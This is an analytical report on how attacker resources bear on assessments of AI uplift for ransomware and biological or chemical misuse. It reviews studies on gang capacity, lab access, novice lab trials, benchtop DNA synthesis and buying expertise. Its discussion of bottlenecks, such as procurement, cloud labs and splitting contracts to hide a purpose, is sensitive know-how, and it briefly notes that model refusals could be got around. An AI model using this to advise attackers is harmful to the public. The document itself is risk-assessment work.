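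The step estimates already include some retrying. Murray and colleagues chose 50% for running code after allowing for a gang that tries a second technique when the first fails. They also use the same probability each time a tactic is used within an attack. An assessor who put that 50% into the retry formula would count some tries twice.

### Where the gang's resources enter

The gang's resources mainly affect how many businesses it can attack. Murray and colleagues assume that half of all attempts fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed. The average is 4.25 person-days, which they round up to five. With six of the ten members working on attacks, the gang could make six attempts a week. They halve this to allow for delays and the difficulty of running many attacks at once, which gives about 150 attempts a year.

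Two other methods give higher numbers. Court cases and industry data suggest that each member carries out three or four successful attacks a year, which implies about 350 attempts for the gang. A gang that needs one ransom a month to keep its members motivated would have to make about 400 attempts. Murray and colleagues settle on 200 attempts, with a range of 75 to 500.

Both higher numbers assume that about 10% of attempts succeed technically, but the step estimates multiply to 6.4%. With 6.4%, the two methods would give roughly 550 and 625 attempts, both above the top of the range. Either the gang makes more attempts than Murray and colleagues assume, the step estimates are too low, or the figures for past successes and the need for a monthly ransom don't apply to this kind of gang.

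The gang's $1 million budget has almost no effect on the result. Tools and servers cost a gang like this only thousands of dollars a month, and it pays its ransomware supplier a share of the takings. Murray and colleagues therefore set no cost limit on the number of attempts. Doubling the number of members, however, would roughly double the capacity figure, so the gang's size is the assumption that needs the most careful justification in this scenario.

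At 200 attempts a year, the gang can expect about 13 technical successes. If the attempts were independent, it would be almost certain to have at least one. The gang benefits from these odds because it doesn't care which business it hits. An attacker who wants to disable one particular power company has far fewer useful attempts, even with a much larger budget.

Murray and colleagues estimate that about ten such gangs exist. If each makes 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per success, the total comes to $102 million a year. An assessor can use these numbers to set a difficulty bar. Suppose that a regulator would tolerate $200 million a year from these gangs. The highest tolerable chance of success then depends on how many attempts a ten-person gang is assumed to make in a year: 33% for 75 attempts, 12.5% for 200, and 5% for 500. The gangs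 would exceed the 5% limit without any AI.

### Adding an AI model

To estimate what AI would change, Murray and colleagues ranked hacking tasks by difficulty, using competition puzzles from Cybench and real software flaws from BountyBench. They then asked experts to imagine that attackers had unrestricted access to an AI model that could solve every task up to a given level, and to estimate the new value of each factor, such as the chance of breaking in.

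Nine experts made the estimates for the gang that attacks small businesses, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts and give estimates. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

These estimates link a test score to a chance of success. For breaking in, the human experts thought that an AI model limited to the easier tasks would hardly help. They expected a jump once it could solve tasks that require exploiting the kind of flaw that lets an attacker in, so a worrying score for this step would be near that jump. But even if the gang could always break in, its total chance of success would rise only from 6.4% to about 10.7%, because the later steps would still stop most attempts. Under the imaginary $200 million limit, that chance would be acceptable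 at 200 attempts a year but not at 500.

The experts also disagreed about who within the tier would benefit. Some argued that AI could raise the average by improving weaker gangs, even if it did nothing for strong ones. Others thought that an established gang at this level must already have the skills in question. If the weaker gangs also carry out fewer attacks, improving them would add less damage than a single average for the whole tier suggests.

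In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI models of October 2025 than with no useful AI. The largest relative increase was for the amateur who sends phishing emails, which fits the pattern in the three-step example. But there was no steady trend from weaker to stronger attackers. The scenarios also differ in targets and methods as well as resources, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of a bigger budget.

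The most useful kind of help seemed to vary with the attacker, though the evidence is weak because it comes from explanations generated by a language model. In those explanations, the phishing amateur would benefit most from personalised emails and research on targets, while a state group attacking a large power company would benefit most from sophisticated software exploits. The AI models of the time couldn't provide such exploits, but a model able to solve all the benchmark tasks probably could. A test of email writing would therefore suit the amateur's profile but reveal little about the state group.

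The number of attempts was never the main reason for an increase. The generated explanations mentioned a greater risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure, which AI wouldn't remove.

### How uncertain the estimates are

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the ranges show why. The gang would succeed in about 0.1% of attempts if every technical step in the ransomware table were at the bottom of its range, and in 43% if every step were at the top. Both extremes are unlikely unless the errors all go in the same direction, which could happen if, for example, small businesses defend themselves much better or worse than the industry reports suggest. With the AI models of October 2025, simulated estimates of annual damage from this scenario range from about $9 million to $1.7 billion.

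On the scenario that both covered, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of actors or the damage from an attack, were up to 70% lower. The experts' estimate of the total increase in damage could be more than ten times larger than the model's. The estimates for the eight scenarios that rely on the language model alone may therefore understate the danger.

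Estimated damage was lower with AI than without it in two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. The generated explanations included the possibility that AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that the language model's ranges were often narrower than those in the original estimates. This excluded some of the most damaging possibilities and lowered the average, so at least part of the apparent reduction in damage is probably an artefact.

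The experts' limited time also shaped the results. To reduce the work, Murray and colleagues didn't ask how AI would affect steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time, which include four of the nine technical steps. Leaving out any one of these is reasonable because it has little room to improve, but an AI model that made all four certain to succeed would raise the gang's total chance of success by about 70%.

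The calculation also treats each step as a complete success or failure, although a real gang might copy half the files it wanted or leave traces that cause trouble later. It doesn't include new defences that businesses might adopt, or safeguards that might keep attackers from using an AI model's full abilities.

The choice of scenarios also contains a resource assumption. Murray and colleagues left out amateurs who attack critical infrastructure because amateurs generally can't do it. If AI made these attacks possible, none of the nine scenarios would show it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method has trouble with attacks nobody currently attempts. The starting number of actors and attempts is zero, so multiplying it gives zero, and someone would have to estimate from scratch how many amateurs would try.

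## What laboratory, equipment and materials is a biological or chemical attacker assumed to have?

Equipment hardly constrained the ransomware gang, but someone who wants to make a biological or chemical weapon needs a place to work, specialised equipment, and materials that governments or suppliers may restrict. An assessor has to decide which of these to assume the attacker has.

### Four levels of laboratory access

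Most descriptions of an attacker's laboratory fit one of four levels, which roughly match the tiers of Zhang's infrastructure scale. *Informing Threat Awareness at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology* (LaLonde, Tobias and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation MITRE, describes actors who could illustrate each level.

| Level | What it grants | What it leaves as an obstacle | Example of an actor |
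|---|---|---|---|
| Home space | A room, some privacy and household goods | Nearly all specialised equipment and materials, safe containment, and ways to check whether a step worked | A "dabbler" with no relevant training and little money |
| Shared or university laboratory | Working equipment, routine supplies and a legitimate reason to be there | Privacy, uninterrupted time, and anything outside the laboratory's normal work | A disgruntled graduate student |
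| Private purpose-built laboratory | Control over the space and its use | Setting it up, running it, finding skilled people, and obtaining restricted materials | A terrorist group with money and relevant experts |
| Large contained facility | Strict containment, permanent staff, production capacity and a state's legal authority | Scientific uncertainty and slow experiments | A state programme |

The dabbler has at most a high-school education, works alone or with a few equally poor accomplices, and has no access to laboratory equipment. LaLonde and colleagues judged in early 2024 that better information from AI would add little to the threat from such a person, unless it helped make up for the missing resources. They thought cheaper, more accessible biotechnology might matter more. Their view of what chatbots know is out of date, but their argument about resources doesn't depend on it.

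The graduate student has skill, shared equipment and little daily supervision, much like the radicalised researcher in Zhang's example. But the student has to hide the work from colleagues, can experiment only occasionally, and risks injury or discovery each time. An assessor who assumes the attacker has "a university laboratory" should therefore also decide how many hours the attacker can work there unobserved, because full-time use would make a shared laboratory closer to a private one.

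LaLonde and colleagues don't assign a particular laboratory to the terrorist group. They place such groups between individuals and states, say that their size and technical ability vary widely, and expect the dangerous ones to have committed leaders, relevant experts, substantial funding and perhaps ties to a state. A private laboratory would free the group from curious colleagues, but the group would still have to test its work repeatedly, which gives the authorities more chances to notice.

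LaLonde and colleagues describe the resources of state programmes as anything from modest to immense, so specifying "a state" as the attacker doesn't settle which laboratory to assume. Containment needs to be specified separately, because a country with many ordinary laboratories may have few or none at the upper biosafety levels, which run from 1 to 4 and indicate how strictly a laboratory contains the organisms it handles. In their sample question, McCaslin and colleagues told the model to assume a high-containment laboratory, which even some states would struggle to provide.

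### Restricted materials

An attacker with a laboratory may still lack the right materials. Belonging to a university microbiology laboratory doesn't entitle anyone to the most tightly controlled pathogens and toxins. A private group could have excellent equipment and still be unable to order anything that a supplier would question. LaLonde and colleagues consider access to biological agents critical for every user, whatever their skill.

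The assessor can assume that the attacker already has a restricted material, has some chance of getting it, or cannot get it. These assumptions lead to very different results, but readers have to guess which one the assessor made if the attacker profile specifies only a "standard laboratory".

The obstacle also differs between types of weapon. Countries can limit nuclear threats by controlling fissile material, but biological threats start from things that are abundant in nature and can be multiplied with common equipment. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) draw this contrast in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* and conclude that skill is one of the main barriers for novices.

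That reasoning applies less well to chemical weapons, because chemicals don't reproduce. A chemical attacker has to buy or make the full quantity, so larger attacks need more starting material and production capacity. An assessor who copies a biological profile into a chemical assessment could therefore assume the attacker has too little space and material for the attack. LaLonde and colleagues estimated that making toxic chemicals with engineered organisms at a meaningful scale would take many years and tens of millions of dollars, which is beyond the means of most private laboratories.

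There is less evidence on AI and chemical laboratory work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems can simplify technical procedures and troubleshoot laboratory errors for both chemical and biological weapons, and can help novices find and interpret relevant information faster than internet searches alone. This evidence is mostly about access to information, and the two laboratory trials discussed next both involved biology.

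### What two laboratory trials supplied

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) noted that existing studies hadn't tested whether general-purpose AI helps malicious actors with practical laboratory research. Romero-Severson and colleagues later ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein.

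*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial that ran from June to August 2025. Participants attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, with non-pathogenic substitutes for anything dangerous. Three tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

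| | Hong and colleagues | Romero-Severson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques | 10 people with no experience of laboratory biology |
| Laboratory | Fully equipped, biosafety level 2 | Working biology laboratory with standard equipment |
| Materials | Everything needed, in an inventory that also contained irrelevant items | Everything needed |
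| Time and attempts | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks; unlimited attempts | About three days per attempt; two attempts |
| Training and help | Safety training and four hours on using AI; no technical help | Safety supervision; expert help when stuck |
| AI access for half the participants | Leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers | OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 |

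Participants in the larger trial had up to 156 hours in the laboratory, or about four working weeks. They received cells, ready-made DNA pieces and the sequences to assemble. An outside service checked their assembled DNA and returned results within a day. That feedback was also a resource, because someone working at home might not find out for weeks that an early step had failed.

Hong and colleagues gave participants much less help in other respects. They set goals but provided no protocols and didn't explain the equipment. Participants couldn't email anyone, post questions online, hire help or study the tasks outside their sessions. The set-up represents an isolated beginner with excellent facilities.

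It's hard to find a beginner with a laboratory among LaLonde and colleagues' actors, because the dabbler has no laboratory and the graduate student isn't a beginner. The nearest match may be a group that has paid for a laboratory but failed to recruit anyone who knows how to use it. The trial is useful for studying skill because it separates skill from equipment, but an assessor shouldn't treat its success rates as the odds for any common type of attacker.

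### What the participants achieved

In the larger trial, four of the 77 participants with AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

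A later analysis that pooled the results from all five tasks suggests that AI access would multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes a moderate reduction, no effect and more than a doubling. For the whole sequence of three core tasks, the same analysis puts the multiplier at about 1.3, again with a wide interval. An assessor therefore shouldn't cube 1.4 to estimate the effect on the sequence, which would give nearly a threefold increase.

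Participants with AI also tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, the share of participants who reached the step was higher with AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organisation that ran the trial, calls the study a snapshot of mid-2025 capabilities and recommends repeating such studies regularly.

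In the Los Alamos pilot, three of the five participants with ChatGPT completed all three days' work on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After second attempts, the totals were four and three. A chemical analysis confirmed the protein in only three cases with ChatGPT and two without. Second attempts narrowed the gap, as the retry formula would predict, but with five people in each group, the difference could easily be luck. The success rate without AI also isn't a reliable measure of what people can do alone, because an expert helped anyone who got stuck.

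### What a stocked laboratory removes from the test

Hong and colleagues did not test whether participants could acquire materials or set up a laboratory. They say their results can't show whether participants could establish a working laboratory on their own or carry out a complete project without further expertise or resources.

Suppose a group has a 10% chance of getting a working laboratory and the materials, and a 5% chance of completing the bench work if it does. Its overall chance of success is 0.5%. The AI model might help in either of two places:

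| | Chance of getting the laboratory and materials | Chance of completing the bench work | Overall chance | Effect seen in a stocked-laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | |
| AI helps only with bench work | 10% | 7% | 0.7% | Gain of 2 percentage points |
| AI helps only with procurement and set-up | 30% | 5% | 1.5% | None |

If AI helps only with bench work, a trial in a stocked laboratory shows a gain ten times the group's real gain of 0.2 percentage points. AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.4 both in the trial and for the group, so readers can't see the overstatement if a report gives only that ratio. If AI helps only with procurement and set-up, the trial shows no gain even though AI has tripled the group's chance of success.

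A null result from such a trial is therefore evidence about hands-on work and the choices people make in the laboratory, but it can't show that AI is useless to someone who still needs a laboratory. A positive result is most relevant to people who already have a laboratory, and would overstate the danger from those who don't.

Hong and colleagues did test a small part of procurement, because participants had to work out what to request from the inventory. Those with AI made their first requests sooner but asked for the correct materials about as often as those without it. The AI models frequently suggested the wrong materials. This is some evidence about planning an order, but none about finding a seller, paying, or explaining the purchase.

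Hong and colleagues gave participants only small volumes of the DNA needed to produce virus particles, which also affected the pass mark. Before the researchers knew which participants had used AI, they cut the required yield to a fifth of the original, to match what their own staff could achieve. Without that change, some participants might have failed because they had too little DNA, and their failure would have looked like a lack of skill.

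### Matching the equipment to the attacker

The usefulness of an AI model's advice can depend on the equipment. While designing the Los Alamos pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and hear, and it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no such button. Switching to ChatGPT o1 for the trial seemed to solve the problem. Advice might be worse for old, improvised or poorly documented equipment than for the standard machines in a professional laboratory, but neither trial tested this.

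Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend matching the equipment to the assumed attacker, so a test for an unsophisticated loner shouldn't require expensive software or high-end computing. For such an attacker, they suggest defining uplift as the ability to finish the procedure without new equipment and with limited, inferior materials. They also propose making a test harder by leaving out some reagents or mislabelling samples.

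The suggestion would bring trials closer to home conditions, but if nearly everyone fails because they lack a material, the trial can't detect differences in skill. Hong and colleagues already had too few successes in a fully equipped laboratory, and a poorly equipped one would probably have produced even fewer. The testers would then have to rely on smaller steps, or test separately whether participants could find substitutes for missing materials.

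### Tests that assume a device

Some tests assume the attacker has a single machine rather than a whole laboratory. DNA synthesis, the manufacture of DNA from a written sequence, is an important case. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes it as the step that turns a digital design into a physical molecule, and therefore as a natural place for a safeguard. Laboratories have usually ordered synthetic DNA from specialised companies. *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices*, a report from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, discusses machines that would let users make it on their own workbench.

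RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) tested what AI agents, meaning models that can use tools and act over several steps, could do with a benchtop DNA synthesizer. This account is based on a summary by a contributor at the University of Virginia, *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026). Eight models worked with a simulated control panel for the machine. Each had to design short pieces of DNA that would fit together into a longer sequence, either for a harmless fluorescent protein or for one segment of an influenza virus.

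Older models, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, consistently made a small error that would have prevented the pieces from joining correctly. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro reliably produced designs that met all the scoring criteria. In one physical check, an agent based on o3 designed DNA for the fluorescent protein, and bacteria carrying the finished DNA glowed green. The agent's laboratory instructions needed only minor changes.

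An assessor can conclude from this that designing the DNA is less of an obstacle than before for someone who has the machine. The agents didn't have to obtain the machine, supply it or keep it working, and RAND had chosen some of the biological components for them. The physical check also required a laboratory to assemble the DNA and grow the bacteria. Better designs wouldn't remove any of those obstacles for the dabbler at home.

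The simulated device also didn't test whether an attacker could get harmful help from the models as released. Four of them refused every request that involved the influenza sequence. RAND's researchers warn against treating these refusals as effective protection, because they didn't seriously try to get around them. They also expect that a person working with the agent would deal with refusals more easily.

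*ABC-Bench* makes a similar assumption about equipment. In one of its tasks, a model writes code for a liquid-handling robot, and an automatic grader checks whether the code runs and specifies the right reagents and volumes. A high score on that task matters only if the attacker has such a robot, in which case it may indicate that the attacker no longer needs some manual skill. Automation can therefore make an assessment depend on the attacker's equipment instead of their skill.

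### How much of a barrier is tacit knowledge?

A laboratory is of little use to someone who lacks the skills to work in it. Written instructions aren't enough to teach those skills, and the usual explanation is tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) traces this idea in the sciences to Michael Polanyi, who argued that science depends on learned practices and implicit standards as well as explicit methods.

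*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) separates tacit knowledge into several types. Somatic knowledge is physical skill, such as the muscle memory for using a pipette, and AI advice may barely affect it. Weak tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that people could put into words but haven't written down. Communal tacit knowledge emerges when people from several fields work together. AI might lower the barriers posed by the last two types, since a model can tailor its instructions and draw on many disciplines.

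The same paper cites Aum Shinrikyo's attempt to make an anthrax weapon as an example of how a lack of skill can hinder an attacker. A key reason the attempt failed was that one of the group's scientists couldn't complete a step in genetic engineering, even though he had the relevant protocols. The group spent tens of millions of dollars on sarin, so a lack of money probably didn't stop it.

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that assessors rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They propose breaking tacit knowledge down into separate capabilities, each of which a model might explain in words. Their main example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist with no real scientific training who taught himself from the internet to carry out difficult chemical syntheses and build a bomb. When unexpected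 problems came up, he kept troubleshooting. Brent and McKelvey claim that his work was more complex than the laboratory techniques needed for animal viruses.

Breivik's case shows that one determined person could carry out chemical synthesis. But we know about him because he succeeded, and we don't know how many others gave up or failed. It also isn't clear that chemical synthesis and virus work are comparable, even if one has more complicated steps. In virus work, cells can die or become contaminated for reasons a beginner doesn't recognise. Breivik also obtained his materials, so his case is as much about procurement as about skill.

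Brent and McKelvey's other evidence is a set of conversations in which three AI models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. The conversations show that the models could describe much of the procedure, but not that a beginner would understand the advice, notice errors in it, or carry it out successfully.

The trial by Hong and colleagues tested this more directly, with newer models, and few participants finished the core sequence. That counts against the strongest version of Brent and McKelvey's argument, at least for beginners who have two months and no human help. But the results for growing cells don't fit the traditional view very well either. This was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher, since it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet 55.3% of participants without AI and 68.8% of those with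 it succeeded. Hong and colleagues call the rate without AI much higher than anticipated, although they had assumed 53% when planning the trial.

Assembling DNA was much harder, and many of the difficulties didn't involve tacit knowledge. Participants had to analyse sequences and choose the right pieces and reagents, and the AI models often got these wrong. Better models could therefore prevent some of the failures without improving anyone's hand skills. RAND's results suggest that newer models have improved at one kind of DNA design, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger effect. However, RAND tested different tasks, and its agents didn't have to advise a beginner.

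Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Video can show some skills that are hard to put into writing, so a novice may be able to learn them alone. Almost anyone can watch it, so it is part of the attacker's baseline resources. An assessor who assumes that novices can't acquire any tacit knowledge would underestimate what they can learn before using an AI model.

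### Whether equipment or skill is the bottleneck

LaLonde and colleagues expect most actors to lack both skills and resources. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), which adapts a list of barriers from a 2018 study by the US National Academies, concludes that AI tools for biology don't overcome the skill and resource barriers to making harmful biological materials. Pannu and colleagues use the same 2018 study to show where AI might reduce barriers. Nearly all the barriers they list concern technique or scientific knowledge, and none concerns getting a laboratory. Their list fits an attacker who already has a laboratory, which may partly explain why the two papers differ in emphasis.

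*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge, responds to the objection that attackers are limited mainly by a lack of equipment and reagents, which such tests don't measure. It argues that laboratory automation, outsourcing and community laboratories may make these resources easier to get, and that some knowledge can help an attacker overcome obstacles to getting them. It also argues that even if the obstacles remain, knowledge of more dangerous threats could increase the expected harm.

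The first two arguments are good reasons to test for knowledge, but they don't justify ignoring resources when interpreting the score. If an assessor thinks an AI model could help someone get equipment, that claim needs a separate test. The argument about expected harm works only if the attacker has some chance of overcoming the other obstacles.

The main constraint seems likely to differ across the four levels of access. In a home space, the lack of equipment and materials will usually stop the attacker before bench skill matters. A beginner who somehow gets into a stocked laboratory is limited by skill and design knowledge, as in Hong and colleagues' trial. An experienced graduate student may be limited instead by secrecy and restricted materials, and a well-funded private group by difficulty finding competent people. A state with good facilities and scientists may face problems that nobody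 yet knows how to solve.

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* warns that if AI makes laboratory work seem more achievable, more people may try it, which raises the chance that one of them succeeds. That could happen even if the failure rate stayed the same, but a trial that recruits and pays its participants can't measure how many more people would try.

A more informative trial would vary the equipment as well as access to AI. One group could work in a stocked laboratory, while another chose harmless supplies from a simulated catalogue on a fixed budget and used only those. Comparing people with and without AI in both settings would show whether AI still helps when people have to equip the laboratory themselves.

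## When can money replace expertise?

A well-funded group that can't do a step itself may be able to pay someone else to do it. It could hire a specialist, contract out part of the work, or rent time in a laboratory it operates over the internet. In the locomotive example, a rich beginner could employ a machinist, send the drawings to a machine shop, or program a rented lathe in another city.

| Purchase | What the buyer gets | What the buyer still has to supply |
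|---|---|---|
| A specialist's time | Practical skill, including tacit knowledge, and someone who can respond when things go wrong | A workplace, a goal, and a way to judge whether the specialist is any good |
| A contract for one piece of work | A finished result from people with their own equipment | A description of the result and a way to check it |
| Time in a remotely operated laboratory | Equipment, supplies and consistent execution | Exact instructions, and an interpretation of what comes back |

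An assessor who assumes that a rich attacker "has" expertise is therefore assuming that at least one of these purchases would work.

### What remote and contract laboratories offer

Customers of a cloud laboratory design and run experiments from a web browser (Ireland, 2022, *What are Cloud Labs?*). Robots do the bench work, using instruments worth millions of dollars. Providers increasingly offer AI-enabled research and analysis too, according to SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute. SIPRI warns that this business model makes export controls harder to apply, presumably because customers can use the equipment without importing it.

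Pannu and colleagues count cloud laboratories among the reasons why tacit knowledge and resources are becoming less of a barrier. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* quotes the US government's definition, in which customers operate these laboratories by specifying experimental protocols in software. Customers therefore still have to know which protocol to specify, because a robot will carry out a bad one as written.

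Cloud laboratories are probably most useful for repeating something that already works. A researcher quoted in Freethink's *Cloud labs are the “ghost kitchens” of science* says that experiments copied from papers often fail, whereas one copied within a cloud laboratory will work again. Contract research companies still depend heavily on skilled staff, who may notice and fix a customer's mistake but may also ask what the work is for.

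As its title suggests, *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* argues that people have overstated the risk. If there are only a few providers, a customer turned away by one has few others to try, and regulators have fewer companies to oversee. An assessor who treats cloud laboratories as a substitute for bench skill would also need to know how often inexperienced customers get the result they wanted, which can't be learned from descriptions of the equipment.

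### Four conditions for buying expertise

A purchase can replace the attacker's own expertise only if the buyer:

1. can specify the task;
2. can check the result;
3. can divide the work without revealing its purpose;
4. finds a seller who neither refuses nor reports the request.

Much of the evidence on these conditions comes from the history of weapons programmes. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) studied the American and Soviet biological programmes and some smaller ones. She argues that a programme can gather the information and expertise it needs and still fail because of how it organises and manages the work. She later published a book of the same name, and *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons* reproduces long extracts from it.

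Specifying a task is difficult because scientists often don't record the changes they make to a procedure, either for lack of time or because they don't realise that a change mattered. A buyer who works from published papers may therefore order the wrong thing without knowing it.

Even the right equipment can be useless to a buyer who doesn't know how to use it. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley recalls that Iraq and Libya both acquired centrifuge technology for enriching uranium. The equipment stayed in its delivery crates because neither country had people who could use it or make the missing parts. She calls a programme's ability to make use of outside help its "absorptive capacity", which depends on what the programme's own people already know.

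A buyer who can't check results may pay for nothing. Ouagrham-Gormley, replying to reviewers in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), says that South Africa's political and military authorities left the director of their biological programme entirely unsupervised, and he diverted its resources for personal gain. Threats don't solve the problem. The Soviet and Iraqi programmes and Aum Shinrikyo all punished failure harshly, and their staff responded by faking results.

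Dividing the work among contractors to hide its purpose makes it harder to do well, because a contractor who doesn't know what a part is for can't warn the buyer that it won't fit. In biological development, the people responsible for different stages talk constantly, because a change that solves one team's problem can create a problem for another. Soviet authorities limited contact between parts of their programme so that nobody would know too much, which caused serious trouble when the programme tried to increase production.

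Sellers can also refuse a request. In an article republished by Softnews, cloud laboratories say that they review all planned experiments and can flag or reject any that look illegal or dangerous. They also argue that digital records make their customers easier to monitor than people in an ordinary laboratory. The biosecurity researcher Filippa Lentzos points out in the same article that these companies are keen to expand their market. None of this shows how often a review would catch a harmful request.

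Secret programmes that employ their own staff face a similar problem, because they need people who won't talk. Ouagrham-Gormley says in the interview that Iraq replaced competent scientists with loyal ones, and that a dentist ran one of South Africa's facilities because the programme's head trusted him. A higher salary may attract more applicants, but the programme can hire only people it trusts.

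The conditions also conflict. The more a buyer tells a specialist, the better the specialist can define the task and judge the result, but the more likely they are to work out the task's purpose. If each condition had a 70% chance of holding, given that the others held, the purchase would succeed only 24% of the time. More money would help with some of this, for example by paying for a second attempt or a second opinion, but the buyer still wouldn't know which of two opinions to believe.

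Software is often easier to buy than laboratory work. A buyer can test a program by running it, and criminal sellers have little reason to object to its purpose. An assessor should therefore judge the four conditions separately for each step and each type of attack.

### Comparing the model with the cheapest alternative

Pannu and colleagues recommend asking how much a model adds to the risk from existing technologies, such as search engines. Where an attacker could buy help, the comparison should include the people and services they could pay for. The model's value on a step is the money, time and risk of exposure it saves the attacker compared with the least demanding alternative.

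Suppose an attacker has three ways to complete one step, all of which would work:

| Route | Money | Time | Risk of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the skill | $2,000 | Six months | None added |
| Hire a specialist | $40,000 | One month | Some |
| Use the model | $500 | One month | None added |

An actor with $30,000 can't afford the specialist, so without the model they would have to learn the skill. The model saves them five months and $1,500. An actor with $1 million could hire the specialist straight away, so the model saves them no time. It saves them $39,500, about 4% of their budget, and they don't have to trust a stranger.

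A rich actor could learn the skill instead of hiring an expert. The choice depends on how much they value time and secrecy. If hiring carries a 10% chance of exposure, and the actor would count exposure as a $500,000 loss, that risk adds $50,000 to the expected cost of hiring.

| Value of a month to the rich actor | Learning | Hiring | Using the model | Value of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $62,000 | $100,000 | $10,500 | $51,500 |
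| $20,000 | $122,000 | $110,000 | $20,500 | $89,500 |

If the rich actor values each month saved at $10,000, they would rather learn than hire. The model then saves them five months and $1,500, the same as it saves the poorer actor, and adds no secrecy because learning was already private. If they value each month at $20,000, they would rather hire, and the model's main benefit is that it avoids exposure. Their preference switches at $17,600 a month, so the assessor needs only a rough idea of how impatient the actor is.

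The budget in an actor profile has to cover the whole project. If $50,000 pays for only one specialist and the project has three steps that each need a different one, the actor has to learn the other two skills or find another way to do those steps. An assessor who checked each step against the full $50,000 would wrongly conclude that the actor could hire all three specialists.

The example also assumes that the model always works. If it fails half the time and the poorer actor always notices, they lose a month and $500 with each failure and still have to learn the skill. On average, the step then takes them four months and costs $1,500, so the model saves two months instead of five. If they don't notice a failure, they carry a faulty result into the next step, which could leave them worse off than without the model. The gain in secrecy is also smaller if the model's developer monitors for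 misuse, because using the model then risks exposure too.

Most uplift trials measure only one of these comparisons. Hong and colleagues didn't let participants hire help, so their results apply to an actor whose alternative to using a model is learning alone. To estimate what a model adds for an actor with $1 million, a trial would need a control group that could pay an expert. Even if the model didn't raise the success rate above that group's, it might make a real attacker harder to detect by reducing the number of outsiders involved. Researchers would miss this effect unless they also recorded how many outsiders each group had to involve.

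### Does a funded group still need its own experts?

The argument that money makes expertise a weak barrier starts from the fact that specialists, contractors and laboratories already sell their services for legitimate work. Pannu and colleagues expect automation to make more of that work available to people without much bench skill. Brent and McKelvey's view of tacit knowledge also supports the argument, because a buyer may be able to specify in a contract any skill that can be put into words.

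Against this, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) argues that biological weapons programmes rarely achieved the results they expected, however much they spent. The extracts from her book give these figures:

| Programme | Duration | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 60 years | About $35 billion | Several working weapons, but work on engineered pathogens remained exploratory |
| United States | 27 years | About $700 million | A small arsenal using half a dozen agents |
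| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassination |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | About $10 million | Failure at every stage |

In her view, these programmes lacked shared working knowledge. Each member of a team holds only part of what the team knows. Hiring the members one by one doesn't reproduce that knowledge, because they have to learn to work together. American weapons scientists told her that they needed about two decades to understand their agents well enough to use them as weapons.

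The table shows that money alone isn't enough, but it's weaker evidence about whether money can buy expertise. According to the extracts, Aum staffed its biological programme with novices, and most of the Iraqi and South African scientists had no practical experience of weapons work. These programmes failed without the right experts, so they don't show what would have happened if such experts had been hired. The American and Soviet programmes had experts, and were the only two that produced working weapons by Ouagrham-Gormley's definition.

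Both sides could cite her account of a Soviet facility founded in the 1970s. It recruited leading virologists from a local university, and experienced weapons scientists from another facility trained them. A state with enough money and authority could evidently assemble a capable team, but the team's members still spent five years learning the work. Few private groups could recruit on that scale or find anyone to train their recruits.

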